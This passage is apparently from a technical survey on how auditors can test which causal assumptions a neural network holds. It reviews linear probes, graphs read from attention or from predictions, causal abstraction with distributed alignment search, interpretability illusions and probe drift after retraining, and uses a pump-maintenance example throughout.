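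The input may also contain the quantity already. Li and colleagues call a world model "learned" only if no equally simple function can recover it from the input. Their example is the vectors many language systems use for words, where one direction may separate male from female terms and another may link countries to their capitals. Simple counts of which words occur together already contain rough versions of these directions, so a network that receives the counts has not learned them by this definition. Likewise, if the pump records have a column for vibration, finding vibration in the activations with a probe shows only that the network did not discard the column. Li and colleagues also require the probe to be simple, since a powerful one could compute the quantity from the activations even if the network had not.

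Even a probe that passes these checks may detect information the network never uses. Each layer of a transformer adds its results to a running total that all later layers receive, so information can pass through the network without affecting the output. Given a description of a hot, shaking pump, a network might predict failure from the heat alone, even if a probe detects the shaking at every layer. Testing whether the network uses the information requires changing its activations and observing the output. Interchange interventions, for example, replace activations with those from another input.

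### States and relations

In the best-known probing study, from 2022, Kenneth Li and other researchers trained a transformer on lists of Othello moves without any description of the board. Rohekar and colleagues recount that the researchers could reconstruct the position of the discs from the network's internal values, and that later work showed a linear probe was enough.

A board position is a state, meaning the values of all the variables at one moment. The probe shows this state but not the rules for flipping discs, which are relations between variables. A correct position after twenty moves is indirect evidence that the network tracks the flips somehow. Probes would give less evidence about the pump, because networks with Model A and Model B could both carry readable values for wear, vibration and failure, and the probes would give the same readings in both.

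An auditor can't train a probe to detect a causal assumption the way they would train one to detect wear. A wear probe learns from both worn and unworn pumps. But a network that treats vibration as a cause of failure does so on every record, so every label is "yes" and the probe has no contrast to learn from. Researchers have avoided this problem by teaching one network thousands of different causal models, or by asking a network about many different causes and effects.

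### One network with 59,049 causal models

Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, took the first approach. Each of their causal models has four variables in a fixed order, with rules of the form

V_j := U_j + w_jj + Σ_{i<j} w_ij V_i

so that each variable is the sum of some noise, an offset and contributions from earlier variables. Every coefficient w is −1, 0 or 1. Six coefficients describe possible arrows and four are offsets, which makes 3^10 = 59,049 models.

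Butkus and Kriegeskorte described these models in a small artificial language, identifying each model by an arbitrary four-letter code. Some lines of text give noisy values of the variables after up to two interventions. Others contain a counterfactual question, with one or two observations and up to two interventions, and the correct mean and standard deviation for each variable. The researchers trained a transformer to predict the next token of this text. It had 12 layers, 8 attention heads and 512 activations per token in each layer. Training ran for 300 rounds of about 1.2 million lines each.

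For 1,000 of the causal models, the training text contained only interventional data and no counterfactual questions. On counterfactual questions about these models, the network's predicted means were off by 0.016 on average, compared with 2.237 for always guessing the overall average. The error for the other models was 0.017. Numbers in the language have one decimal place, so most of the answers must have been exactly right. The network could not have memorised these answers, and Butkus and Kriegeskorte conclude that it combined causal structures learned from the data with a general method for answering counterfactuals.

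They present this as evidence against Judea Pearl's argument that networks trained to predict passively received data can learn only associations. But the training text described interventions and included worked counterfactual answers for 58,049 other models. The pump operator's logs contain neither, so the experiment gives no reason to think a network could choose between Models A and B from those logs.

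To look for the causal models inside the network, Butkus and Kriegeskorte trained linear probes on the activations at the last letter of the code. They used 57,049 of the models for training and 1,000 others for testing. Guessing would be right 33% of the time. The probes read the six possible arrows with these accuracies:

| Layer | V1→V2 | V1→V3 | V1→V4 | V2→V3 | V2→V4 | V3→V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
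| 1 | 33% | 33% | 32% | 32% | 32% | 35% |
| 3 | 40% | 36% | 35% | 37% | 34% | 38% |
| 5 | 60% | 42% | 38% | 58% | 44% | 58% |
| 7 | 76% | 59% | 45% | 77% | 60% | 69% |
| 9 | 76% | 65% | 62% | 72% | 66% | 67% |
| 12 | 72% | 66% | 64% | 67% | 66% | 66% |

The code is arbitrary, and the probes do no better than chance at the first layer, so the structure they find in later layers must come from the network's weights. An auditor wants to decode relations that the network has stored permanently, rather than states, and these probes do that.

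The probes are far too inaccurate for an audit. Even with the best layer for each arrow, they are right between 65% and 77% of the time. If their errors were independent, they would get all six arrows right for only about 12% of the causal models. Yet the network answers questions about these models almost perfectly, so it must have information that the linear probes miss. It may store some of this information in a form that no linear probe can decode, or compute it only after it receives the question. An auditor who relied on these probes would attribute to the network many mistaken assumptions that it doesn't make.

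Butkus and Kriegeskorte also edited the activations. In their example, they adjusted the layer 3 activations in small steps until the probe read the V1→V2 coefficient as 1 instead of 0. They then asked the network what would have happened, given certain observed values of V1 and V4, if V3 had been set to 0.9. The network's answers changed to match the altered causal model, which suggests that it uses the structure the probe found. The probe for this coefficient is right only 40% of the time at layer 3, so a probe can apparently show where to change a coefficient even if it often misreads it.

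An auditor of an ordinary system does not have 57,049 known causal models to train the probes on. Butkus (2025) calls it an open question whether the findings extend to real language models and more complex causal structures.

### Reading attention as a causal graph

Rohekar and colleagues need no labelled causal models, because they derive a graph from the attention values that a transformer computes for a single input. In the last attention layer, the network multiplies a matrix of attention values, A, by a matrix containing one row of numbers for each token. A linear causal model has a similar form. If G holds the strengths of its arrows and U its noise, then

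X = GX + U, and therefore X = (I − G)^(−1) U

Each entry of (I − G)^(−1) is the total effect of one variable on another, summed over all paths. Rohekar and colleagues rescale A so that its diagonal entries are 1 and treat the result as this matrix of total effects.

Two tokens can have a large attention value without a causal arrow between them. Suppose the first token affects the second with strength 0.5, and the second affects the third with strength 0.5. The total effect of the first token on the third is 0.25, although no arrow joins them. Rohekar and colleagues compute the correlations that the attention matrix implies, test which pairs of tokens become independent once other tokens are known, and remove the arrows between those pairs. The procedure allows for hidden common causes, so it leaves the direction of some links undecided.

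The interpretation requires that noise terms be independent and have equal variance, and that no variables be independent merely because effects cancel out. It also assigns the whole causal structure to the last attention layer and treats everything the earlier layers compute as noise terms. Attention values are never negative, so on this reading no token can have a negative total effect on another, which makes it hard to represent something like a damper that prevents failures. Each attention head yields its own graph, and the Othello network tested has eight heads in its last layer.

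They tested the idea by giving sequences of random legal moves to networks trained on about 132,000 real Othello games and 2.9 million chess games. For each sequence, they calculated a confidence score, which measured how clearly the independence tests separated linked tokens from unlinked ones. The networks were more likely to produce a legal next move when this score was high. In Othello, the difference in scores between legal and illegal moves was statistically significant for sequences of 15 to 22 moves. With raw attention values, it was significant only at 20 moves. Removing the attention heads with the lowest scores also did less harm than removing those with the highest.

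This shows that the scores are related to performance, but the arrows could still be wrong. A sequence that resembles the training games might produce both clearer attention patterns and more legal moves, even if the graph doesn't describe how the game works.

### Recovering a graph from predictions

*TRACE* (Math and Lienhart, 2026) uses only a network's predictions and applies to sequences of events, such as the fault codes a car records. A network trained to predict the next code gives a probability for every code, given the ones before it. TRACE checks whether knowing about an earlier event changes the probability of a later one, given everything that came before both. To find delayed effects, it replaces the events in between with random ones, so that the earlier event cannot affect the later one through them. It draws an arrow when the average change exceeds a threshold.

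In a test with 1,000 types of event and a known causal model, TRACE achieved an F1 score of 0.91. This score combines the share of reported arrows that are real with the share of real arrows found. A simpler test based on the same network's predictions scored 0.69. Attention values scored 0.50, but Math and Lienhart took these from a different type of transformer and only applied a threshold to them, so the comparison does not test Rohekar and colleagues' procedure. When the network's predictions were worse, TRACE tended to miss real arrows rather than report false ones. Math and Lienhart also applied TRACE to real car logs with about 29,100 types of event.

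Math and Lienhart presented a later version at a workshop at the ICML machine learning conference in July 2026. In *Your autoregressive model already reveals the causal graph*, they prove that reducing the ordinary training loss also reduces an upper bound on the errors in the recovered graph. *seq2cause* (2026) extends the same kind of test to final outcomes as well as events.

The guarantees assume that the log includes every common cause, but the pump logs omit wear. If vibration comes before failure in the log, TRACE would draw an arrow from vibration to failure whether Model A or Model B is true, because the dependence between them is hundreds of times larger than the thresholds that Math and Lienhart used. Better training wouldn't help, because the logs fit both models equally well. Math and Lienhart recommend treating the graphs as hypotheses for an expert to check.

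### A graph of the input

Both methods produce a graph of one input. If the method's assumptions hold, an arrow in the graph of a car's log means that one recorded event helped cause another in that car. This differs from what the network assumes about cars in general, and the difference is greater for text. In the sentence "vibration does not cause failure", the word "vibration" may strongly affect the network's prediction of the word "failure". A graph over the tokens would then connect the two words, even though the sentence denies that vibration causes failure.

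An auditor could combine graphs from many logs to see which arrows recur. The recurring arrows would come closer to showing a general assumption, though only about how logged events follow one another. They wouldn't show whether the system predicts fewer failures after someone fits a damper, unless the logs covered such cases.

Butkus and Kriegeskorte's probes avoid this problem because their network had to retrieve each causal model from its weights. For a system that advises on pumps, the corresponding test would be to probe the activations for the V→F arrow when the input mentions the pump but contains no causal claims.

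### The finding that five controls undid

Auditors would have a shortcut if a network trained only to predict always learned the causal graph too. Lade, Jasti and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Bottlenecks Don't Discover Causal Structure (But Here's What They Actually Do)*, at first thought they had found one. They trained Mamba, a type of sequence model without attention, to predict the next step of several variables that change over time. They then multiplied its input weights by its output weights to score every possible arrow in the graph, and the scores seemed to recover the correct graph. They measured success by the probability that a real arrow scores higher than an absent one, where guessing gives 0.5.

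The researchers first compared Mamba with a purely linear network, which matched or beat it on all six synthetic datasets. On a small chaotic system, the linear network scored 0.94 and Mamba 0.52. The apparent discovery was ordinary linear regression done with more computation. The researchers then compared the method with a carefully tuned Lasso, a regression that sets weak coefficients to zero. Across 48 test settings, the network recovered a better graph than Lasso in 6 and made better predictions in none.

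Next they used data from outside their own generators. On Lorenz-96, a standard simulated system whose true graph is known, Mamba scored 0.722, while PCMCI, a classical causal discovery method, scored 0.986. Mamba appeared to lead on climate records, but that ranking depended on how the researchers defined the true graph. Their first list of six arrows included two between El Niño and the Southern Oscillation Index, which are the same physical signal with opposite signs. Granger causality, a classical test of whether one series helps to predict another, ranked first of six methods with those two arrows included and last without them.

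The most striking early claim, that interventional data helped the network more than it helped Lasso, depended largely on the amount of data and the type of intervention. The network initially seemed to benefit more in all 12 configurations, with p-values below 0.00001, but the runs with interventions also had more data. When the researchers gave the comparison runs equally large datasets, about 60% of the advantage disappeared. The interventions were also unusual because they gave the chosen variable a new random value at every step. When the researchers held it constant instead, as in do(X = c), the network had a significant advantage in only 3 of 12 configurations, and the average advantage was 0.002.

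For the last control, Lade and colleagues gave the Granger test the same randomised data. The test showed the same kind of gain as the network, and with 30 variables it gained more (0.095, compared with at most 0.054 for the network). They conclude that the remaining effect came from coping well with corrupted data. Before adding these controls, they had increased the repeated runs from 5 to 20, which made the mistaken result look more certain.

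The network kept a few narrow advantages. For example, it produced better graphs than the tuned baselines in one configuration with mildly non-linear data. The experiments don't refute TRACE, because TRACE queries a network's predictions and does not read its weights. But in their main comparison, Math and Lienhart tested TRACE only against other ways of reading networks and against naive guesses. Lade and colleagues' experience suggests adding a tuned classical method to that comparison, using few enough event types for the method to run.

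Good prediction may also fail to produce a causal graph for more general reasons. According to *Causal Local States* (2026), a variable's true causes are its best predictors in principle, but with limited data some arrows matter much less for prediction than others. Hidden common causes also create non-causal links that help with forecasting. In *CausalNTP*, Arpit (2026) reports that transformers trained to predict the next token don't learn to rely only on causally relevant tokens, whatever order the tokens come in. More data and larger models don't remove the resulting errors on unfamiliar inputs. This could affect TRACE's test for delayed effects, because random intermediate events create sequences unlike those in training.

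### How far this has reached large language models

Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, decoded causal direction from eight general-purpose language models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Their questions came from CLadder, a set of short causal problems, and included 80 in which the evidence contradicts common sense, such as a fictional world where smoking prevents lung cancer. They trained a linear probe only on questions that agree with common sense, then applied it unchanged to these 80.

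In every model, the probe was at least 96.9% accurate at recovering the answer that the evidence supported. The models' own yes-or-no answers were right between 35% and 52.5% of the time. Probes trained on shuffled labels did at least 30 percentage points worse than those trained on the real labels. Ding and Zhang also took one model's activations and removed the direction that distinguishes a causal question from its reverse. Removing a random direction had no detectable effect, while removing this one eliminated 96% of the difference between the model's responses to the two questions. But moving the activations along it did not reliably change the model's answers.

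The probe results are less secure than their accuracy suggests because, as Ding and Zhang acknowledge, the labels partly coincided with the format of the question. They therefore wrote stricter questions that separate direct causes from common causes and mere correlation. In a model with 14 billion parameters, the probe was right on all of these questions, but the model also answered them all correctly, so there was no longer a gap between the two. When the researchers left two related families of questions out of the probe's training, the probe's accuracy on one of them fell to 8%, although the model still answered every question correctly. Probes also transferred poorly between differently worded templates, averaging 67% accuracy.

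Here the probe detects a causal claim in the prompt. It doesn't show what the model would assume about smoking without the fictional evidence. The result could even mislead an auditor, since a model whose activations reflect the evidence may still give advice based on common sense. Ding and Zhang found a simpler remedy for some of these failures. When they asked one model to choose between two arrows labelled A and B, its accuracy rose from 26% to 99%. An auditor should try rewording the question before concluding that only a probe can find the answer.

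As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a comparable decoding of causal relations, rather than concepts, from a frontier model. The largest model Ding and Zhang tested belongs to the Qwen2.5 family from 2024. Their method requires access to activations, so outside researchers can apply it only to models whose weights are public. Auditing a closed model would require its developer to run the probes or provide access.

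## Checking that the structure found is the one the system uses

To check whether a network uses the structure a probe finds, an auditor changes the activations and compares the effect on the output with what the proposed causal model predicts. Causal abstraction is the formal standard for this test. It is demanding if the auditor limits how activations may translate into the model's variables, but without such limits it rules out almost nothing.

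### Swapping one step of a computation

A puzzle called hierarchical equality shows how the test works. The input is four items, a, b, c and d, and the answer is true if (a = b) = (c = d), meaning that the items match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. This is a small causal model with two intermediate variables, "left pair equal" and "right pair equal". A network might solve the puzzle in some other way, and its answers alone would not show which method it used.

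An interchange intervention tests whether a particular set of activations stands for "left pair equal":

1. Run the network on a base input, (1, 1, 2, 3). The left pair is equal and the right pair is not, so the answer is false.
2. Run it on a source input, (4, 5, 6, 6), and save the activations in question. Now the left pair is unequal and the right pair is equal, so the answer is false again.
3. Run the base input once more, but overwrite those activations with the saved ones and let the later layers finish the computation.
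4. Compare the result with the algorithm's. With "left pair unequal" swapped in, both pairs count as unequal, so the answer should be true.

To pass, the network has to behave as if only the left pair had changed. It can't pass by copying the answer to either input, because neither input gives "true" by itself.

A causal model A is a causal abstraction of a network N if this kind of agreement holds for every input x and every intervention i that has a counterpart in A:

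τ(N_i(x)) = A_τ(i)(τ(x))

Here τ is the alignment map, which translates activations into the variables of A. The equation means that intervening on the network and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then intervening on the causal model. Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand that meets this standard for hierarchical equality. With three possible shapes, there are 81 inputs, 6,561 combinations of a base and a source, and 531,441 of a base with a separate source for each pair. The network and the algorithm agree on all of them.

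Trained networks rarely agree with an algorithm that well, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of interchange interventions after which the network and the causal model give the same output. If the base and the source are the same input, the swap changes nothing and the score equals ordinary accuracy.

The same test could help with the pump if the two models give different forecasts for some inputs. Suppose the network's input records list both wear and vibration. The base is a worn pump that isn't vibrating, the source is an unworn pump that is, and the auditor replaces the base's activations for vibration with the source's. The forecast should stay at 50% if the network forecasts failure from wear, as in Model A, and rise from 6.2% to 36.2% if it follows Model B. The two models' forecasts for such records would already differ without a swap, but the swap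 adds evidence that the forecast depends on the network's encoding of vibration and not on something that usually accompanies it.

With the original logs, which omit wear, the swap cannot tell the two models apart. Vibration raises the forecast from 6.2% to 36.2% under both, because it predicts failure equally well whether it is a symptom or a cause. Any estimate of wear inside the network could contain no information beyond the vibration reading.

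### Searching for the right activations

Networks often spread a variable over many activations, which makes it hard to know what to swap. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a tiny network that computes "p and q". With 1 for true and 0 for false, its two activations are

h_1 = 0.94p − 0.34q and h_2 = 0.34p + 0.94q

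and it answers "true" if they add up to more than 1.8. It is always right. Suppose an auditor guesses that h_1 stands for p. The base has p false and q true, and the source has both true. After the swap, the algorithm's answer is true, but the activations add up to only 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network answers "false". The guess fails because each activation mixes p and q. Rotating the pair of activations by 20 degrees gives two new coordinates that equal p and q exactly, and swapping those works every time.

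Distributed alignment search finds such a rotation automatically. The auditor chooses a causal model, a layer, and the number of rotated coordinates to assign to each variable. The search starts from a random rotation and performs interchange interventions on the rotated coordinates, rotating the result back each time so the network can finish its computation. Where the network's answer differs from the causal model's, gradient descent adjusts the rotation, but not the network's weights, to bring the two answers closer. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) explains that the method also reserves some coordinates for activity that plays no part in the causal model.

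The search found rotations that scored 100% for both a small network trained on hierarchical equality and a language model that judges whether one sentence implies another when the two differ by a single word. In the second case, the causal model had one intermediate variable, whether the first word implies the second, as "dog" implies "mammal". But Geiger, Wu and colleagues could split the aligned activations into one part for each word. The network had represented the two words separately and had not yet computed the relation between them. The equality network passed the same check, since its activations for "left pair equal" did not split into the two items. A perfect score can therefore occur at a point where the network represents the inputs to a judgement but has not yet computed the judgement itself.

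Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, extended the search to learn how many coordinates each variable needs, and applied it to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The prompt gives a price range and an amount, and Alpaca has to say whether the amount is in the range. It is right 85% of the time. The researchers tested four algorithms, each of which would solve the task perfectly:

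| Algorithm | What it works out first | Best score | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Whether the amount is above the lower limit | 90% | about 50% |
| Left and right boundary | Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 86% | about 50% |
| Mid-point distance | The middle of the range | 70% | about 60% |
| Bracket identity | The range as a single unit | 72% | about 60% |

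The two boundary algorithms score at least as well as Alpaca itself, which is possible because a swap sometimes corrects a mistake. The other two fall well short. Each score is the best from three runs and many positions in the network, so luck raises all four, including those of the wrong algorithms. Wu and colleagues also tested the left and right boundary algorithm on 1,000 prompts that Alpaca answers incorrectly. It still scored 71%, which suggests that Alpaca uses much the same steps when it makes mistakes. An auditor would want to know this because mistaken advice most needs explaining.

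### Any algorithm fits if the map is free

Distributed alignment search trains its map to make the network agree with the auditor's causal model. A sufficiently flexible map might therefore produce the agreement by itself. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that such maps exist. The map in distributed alignment search is a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. If the map can be any reversible function, then any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network, provided that five assumptions hold:

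- The possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has room to lay out the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues show that, ignoring rounding, the second almost certainly holds for untrained transformers. The third can fail in theory, but in practice language models seem able to produce all their outputs.

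The equality puzzle shows roughly why the theorem is true. Every input produces distinct activations, so a flexible enough map can compute the algorithm's variables from those activations and write them into separate coordinates. A swap then creates a combination such as "left pair from (4, 5, 6, 6), everything else from (1, 1, 2, 3)". No ordinary input produces this combination, so the map can send it to any activations that make the later layers output "true". The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist.

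The theorem covers only algorithms that give the same answers as the network on ordinary inputs, so an auditor can't use it to attribute Model A to a network whose forecasts for worn and unworn pumps follow Model B. It does undermine any claim about the steps between input and answer, such as whether the network estimates wear before it forecasts failure.

### Aligning an algorithm with an untrained network

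The experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. Sutter and colleagues used three-layer networks for the hierarchical equality task and compared rotations with non-linear maps, which were reversible neural networks of up to ten layers. With rotations, the scores for the equality variables fell substantially in the third layer, which would normally suggest that the variables are easier to find early in the computation. With the non-linear maps, the scores were close to perfect in every layer. The most complex maps still scored above 80% on networks with random weights.

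The exception was an algorithm that copies the first item and then computes the answer in a single step. Its score stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their map was too small, since the activations seem to contain the first item.

The second task used Pythia, a family of language models available at many stages of training. Each prompt introduces two people, describes one giving something away, and stops just before the recipient's name. The algorithm's one intermediate variable records whether the giver was named first or second. Of the models tested, only those with 160 and 410 million parameters learn to name the recipient. Yet the non-linear map aligned the algorithm perfectly with untrained models of every size. It also aligned the algorithm, though less accurately, with the fully trained models of 31 and 70 million parameters, which fail the task.

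The untrained Pythia models have no method for finding the recipient, so the map must have supplied it. The names are still present in the activations, and a map that is a neural network can learn to pick out the right one. Richens and colleagues had described this kind of problem in methods that learn from labels, where it can be unclear whether the world model is in the agent, the probe, or the two combined.

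### What rotations can and cannot settle

The theorem proves that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples, or that a learned map would work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting. In one of their experiments, a map trained on sentences with one set of names scored low on sentences with another set. Auditors can use this kind of test to catch a map that does the computation itself. The test inputs have to differ in kind from the training examples, because the same maps did generalise to unseen sentences with familiar names.

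Rotations also distinguished trained networks from untrained ones. The 410-million-parameter Pythia model starts to find the recipient after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer non-linear map scored nearly 100% at every stage, including before training. Rotation scores rose with the model's performance and approached 100% only at the end.

This result favours rotations, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify the intuition. The rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a rotation may learn part of the task. A rotation for a large model has plenty of capacity to do so. Alpaca's has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers.

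An auditor who restricts the map to rotations assumes that the network encodes each variable linearly, in its own directions. If a network instead represented a vibrating pump by giving two activations the same sign, whatever their sizes, no rotation would put vibration in its own coordinate. The auditor would get a low score and might conclude that the network doesn't use vibration. Researchers have found evidence of non-linear encodings in real networks. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their search could miss variables stored in a highly non-linear way, and that a failed search doesn't show that the structure is absent.

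The dilemma in Sutter and colleagues' title is that a rotation can miss variables that a network uses, while a more flexible map can find variables that the network doesn't use. The drop in the third layer of the equality networks is an example. The equality variables may still be there in a non-linear form, or the flexible map may have reconstructed them, and researchers can't tell which from the scores. Researchers who train probes faced the same trade-off between complexity and accuracy for years without settling it.

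In an audit of change, if retraining replaces a linear encoding of vibration with a non-linear one, the score for rotations will fall even though the causal assumption hasn't changed. A more flexible map would restore the score, but it might also give a high score if the system no longer made that assumption.

### More than one causal model can pass

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Maniu and colleagues, 2025) describes distributed alignment search as a "what-then-where" strategy, because researchers first propose an algorithm and then look for it in the network. The search can find where one algorithm fits well without ruling out another. According to Sutter and colleagues, Méloux and colleagues showed that many algorithms can align with the same network.

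The alternatives are often harmless because they describe the same computation in more or less detail. Geiger and colleagues show that every alignment amounts to ignoring some activations, merging others into single variables, and merging some of those variables' values. They give the example of a network that finds the larger of two positive numbers, x_1 and x_2. It computes the amount by which x_1 exceeds x_2 (or zero), the amount by which x_2 exceeds x_1 (or zero), and the sum of the two numbers, then halves the total. An auditor can ignore the activation for the sum, merge the other two, and keep only whether x_1 is at least as large as x_2. The resulting algorithm outputs x_1 if it is and x_2 otherwise, which is a simpler but still correct description of the network. The two boundary algorithms that fit Alpaca are compatible in the same way, since the first is the second without one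 of its variables.

Other rival models disagree about what would happen under an intervention. If one passing model has an arrow from vibration to failure and another doesn't, the auditor does not yet know what the system assumes about dampers. A higher score for one model is weak evidence in its favor if scores vary by as much between separate runs. The auditor needs inputs on which the two models predict different results after a swap, such as the records that list wear.

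### When a swap works for the wrong reason

Limiting the map to rotations doesn't prevent every false success. Suppose a network forecasts failure from heat alone. One of its activations, h_1, is 1 if the pump is vibrating and 0 otherwise, but the later layers don't use it. Another, h_2, is 0 for every ordinary input, though the later layers would forecast failure if it rose. For ordinary inputs, (h_1, h_2) is therefore (1, 0) if the pump is vibrating and (0, 0) if it isn't.

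An auditor swaps the coordinate along the diagonal, halfway between the two. Replacing the still pump's value with the vibrating pump's gives (0.5, 0.5), and the forecast rises because h_2 is now above zero. The swap has carried information from an activation the network ignores into a pathway it never normally uses, but the result looks as though the network uses vibration to predict failure. Distributed alignment search would tend to find this diagonal, because its training rewards any rotation that produces the predicted output.

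Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues called such results interpretability illusions. Lin and Liu (2026) recount in *Position* that Makelov's group changed what seemed to be the right direction for a known feature and got the expected change in behaviour. The group then got the same change from a direction at right angles to it, so the effect was not specific to the feature. Zhengxuan Wu and others disputed the illusion argument in a 2024 reply. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the paper it disputes, so the disagreement is within the group that developed the method.

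Auditors can test for the problem before the dispute is settled. In the pump example, swapping h_1 alone leaves the forecast unchanged, which shows that the network doesn't use its encoding of vibration. Auditors can also check whether the edited activations resemble any that real inputs produce. Here they don't, because h_2 is never 0.5 in ordinary use. An unusual combination is a reason to look for another pathway, but it doesn't prove there is an illusion, since every swap that mixes two inputs creates something slightly new.

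### Does the test assume what it sets out to prove?

Richens and colleagues raise the more basic objection that a common argument for world models "risks circular reasoning". Interpretability researchers often argue that an agent has a world model because it adapts consistently when they edit its representation of the world. But consistent adaptation under interventions is close to what Richens and Everitt's theorem requires of an agent, and any agent that meets this requirement must already have a causal model.

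The objection is strong against claims that a system has a causal model at all. A network's responding to every swap as a causal model predicts is nearly the same fact as its having that model, so the auditor should not count the responses as independent support. The objection is weaker when the auditor compares candidate models. Two of the four algorithms failed on Alpaca, so the method doesn't just confirm whatever the researcher assumes, at least when the map is a rotation. The auditor could also recover the causal model from behaviour, which would provide a partly separate check because that method needs no alignment map.

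### The assumptions that papers leave out

A high score supports a causal claim only under what Lin and Liu call identification assumptions. For causal abstraction, they list two: that the correspondence between the network and the causal model holds under intervention, and that the search finds a real alignment rather than a statistical accident. The score tests neither assumption. They contrast this with econometrics, where a paper that claims a causal effect normally states the assumptions that let the data determine it.

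To see how often interpretability researchers do the same, Lin and Liu had two people code 30 papers. Neither coder found a section on identification assumptions in any of them. Depending on the coding rule, 19 to 26 papers treated a measure such as an alignment score as if it were enough to support the causal claim. All three papers on causal abstraction did so even under the stricter rule.

The first of these findings is weaker than it sounds, because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic publication details, and an abstract would rarely reveal whether the main text has such a section. The coders also agreed in only 57% of cases on how much a paper disclosed. A separate audit searched the main texts of ten papers and found no dedicated section either. Six of the ten discussed their assumptions in part, but none included a test that could have refuted those assumptions. One person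 coded these deliberately chosen papers, so the result shows that the omission occurs in prominent work, but not how common it is.

### A procedure for auditors

An auditor can prevent many false successes by settling the terms of the test before seeing any scores.

1. Fix the class of alignment maps in advance, along with the layers to search, the number of coordinates per variable and the score that counts as a pass. Otherwise, the auditor can respond to each failure by trying a more flexible map until something passes. The written plan should also state why a linear encoding is plausible for these variables and what result would count against it. If there is good reason to use non-linear maps, the auditor should report the score at each level of complexity.

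2. Run the same search where it ought to fail. One control is an untrained network with the same design. Wu and colleagues did this for Alpaca and obtained scores of up to 69%, barely above the 66% that comes from always giving the most common answer. They could even find a rotation that shifted the untrained network's output towards the words "dog" and "give" instead of "yes" and "no". A random rotation of the trained network is another control, and it reduced the score at one position from 83% to 53%. The auditor should also include algorithms that solve the task in ways the system probably doesn't, and give every control as many attempts as the favoured hypothesis.

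3. Test the finished map on inputs that differ in kind from those used to train it. Wu and colleagues trained a map on prices between $5.49 and $8.49, then tested it on prices between $2.51 and $5.51, and the score stayed at about 95%. It was 83% when they put irrelevant text before the prompt, and 83% again when Alpaca had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No". The map for the untrained network scored 0% on all such checks. For the pump, the auditor could change the make of the pump, the wording of the records and the order in which they list wear and vibration.

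4. Report every causal model that passes, including those the auditor finds implausible, and say where their predictions differ. The list will cover only the models that somebody thought to test. If Model A and Model B both pass, the auditor has to report that the test did not settle whether the system expects a damper to prevent failures.

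## Comparing the system before and after training

Suppose a company trains its pump-maintenance system further on a year of new repair reports. An auditor has both versions, and a probe that detected vibration well in the old one. In the old version, a vibrating pump scores 1 along a certain direction in the activations and a still pump scores 0, and the probe reports vibration above 0.5. If retraining turns this direction by 70 degrees, a vibrating pump scores only 0.34 on the old probe, which now reports that every pump is still. The auditor could wrongly conclude that the new version no longer represents vibration, when it may still represent it well and draw the same conclusions from it. The auditor could just as easily miss a real change, because the probe can keep working after training has removed the causal arrow from vibration to failure.

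An auditor can't know in advance whether tools built for a model before training will still work afterward. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, reports that probes get worse when trained on one checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) and applied to another. Even the components that carry out an algorithm can change while the algorithm persists. However, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes for harmful requests survived a kind of retraining that rotated the relevant directions. The same paper recounts that a dictionary of features from one small model, Gemma v1 2B, described the chat version of that model poorly.

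### What each combination of results means

The auditor therefore needs a second kind of evidence, namely the system's answers about interventions, such as its forecast of the failure rate if someone suppresses vibration. These answers don't depend on the encoding. Together with the probe, they give four possible results:

| | Answers about interventions stay the same | Answers about interventions change |
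|---|---|---|
| Probe reading stays the same | No revision found, though one may exist under conditions nobody tested | The system probably uses the variable differently; rule out changes in its utilities or its reading of the question |
| Probe reading changes | Probably a new encoding; repair the probe and don't report a revised assumption | Something that affects advice has changed; repair the probe, then test the arrow |

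The top right cell is the case an auditor who relies on probes will miss, and there is good evidence that it occurs. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) studied six language models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Each model had to judge whether a human or an AI wrote a German text. Linear probes separated the two kinds of text well in both versions, but the models' own answers did not. Post-training made the answers worse on average, lowering the models' sensitivity by 0.34 (in units of the spread of the evidence within each kind of text).

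Laubrock found the reverse for statements containing a negation. In every model, probes could decode almost perfectly whether such a statement was true, but several of the original models didn't use this information in their answers until post-training taught them to. In a separate experiment, adding 2,000 correctly labelled authorship judgements to the training data improved the answers on newspaper and textbook texts and inverted them on chat messages, while the results of probes on the text itself changed little. These are judgements about text rather than causal assumptions. But if a network stopped using vibration to forecast failure, an auditor would likewise find that its advice had changed while a probe could still decode vibration.

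In the bottom right cell, the changed reading does not confirm the changed answers, because retraining may have rotated the direction for vibration and separately revised the system's assumption about dampers. Unchanged answers in the top left cell can also mislead, because training can teach a system to describe dampers as it always did while recommending them more often. The auditor should therefore infer some of the answers from the system's choices.

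### Repairing the probe

The simplest repair is to refit the probe on the new version. This assumes the auditor still has labelled records and the label still matches a variable in the system. Refitting shows whether the variable can still be read, but not whether the system uses it.

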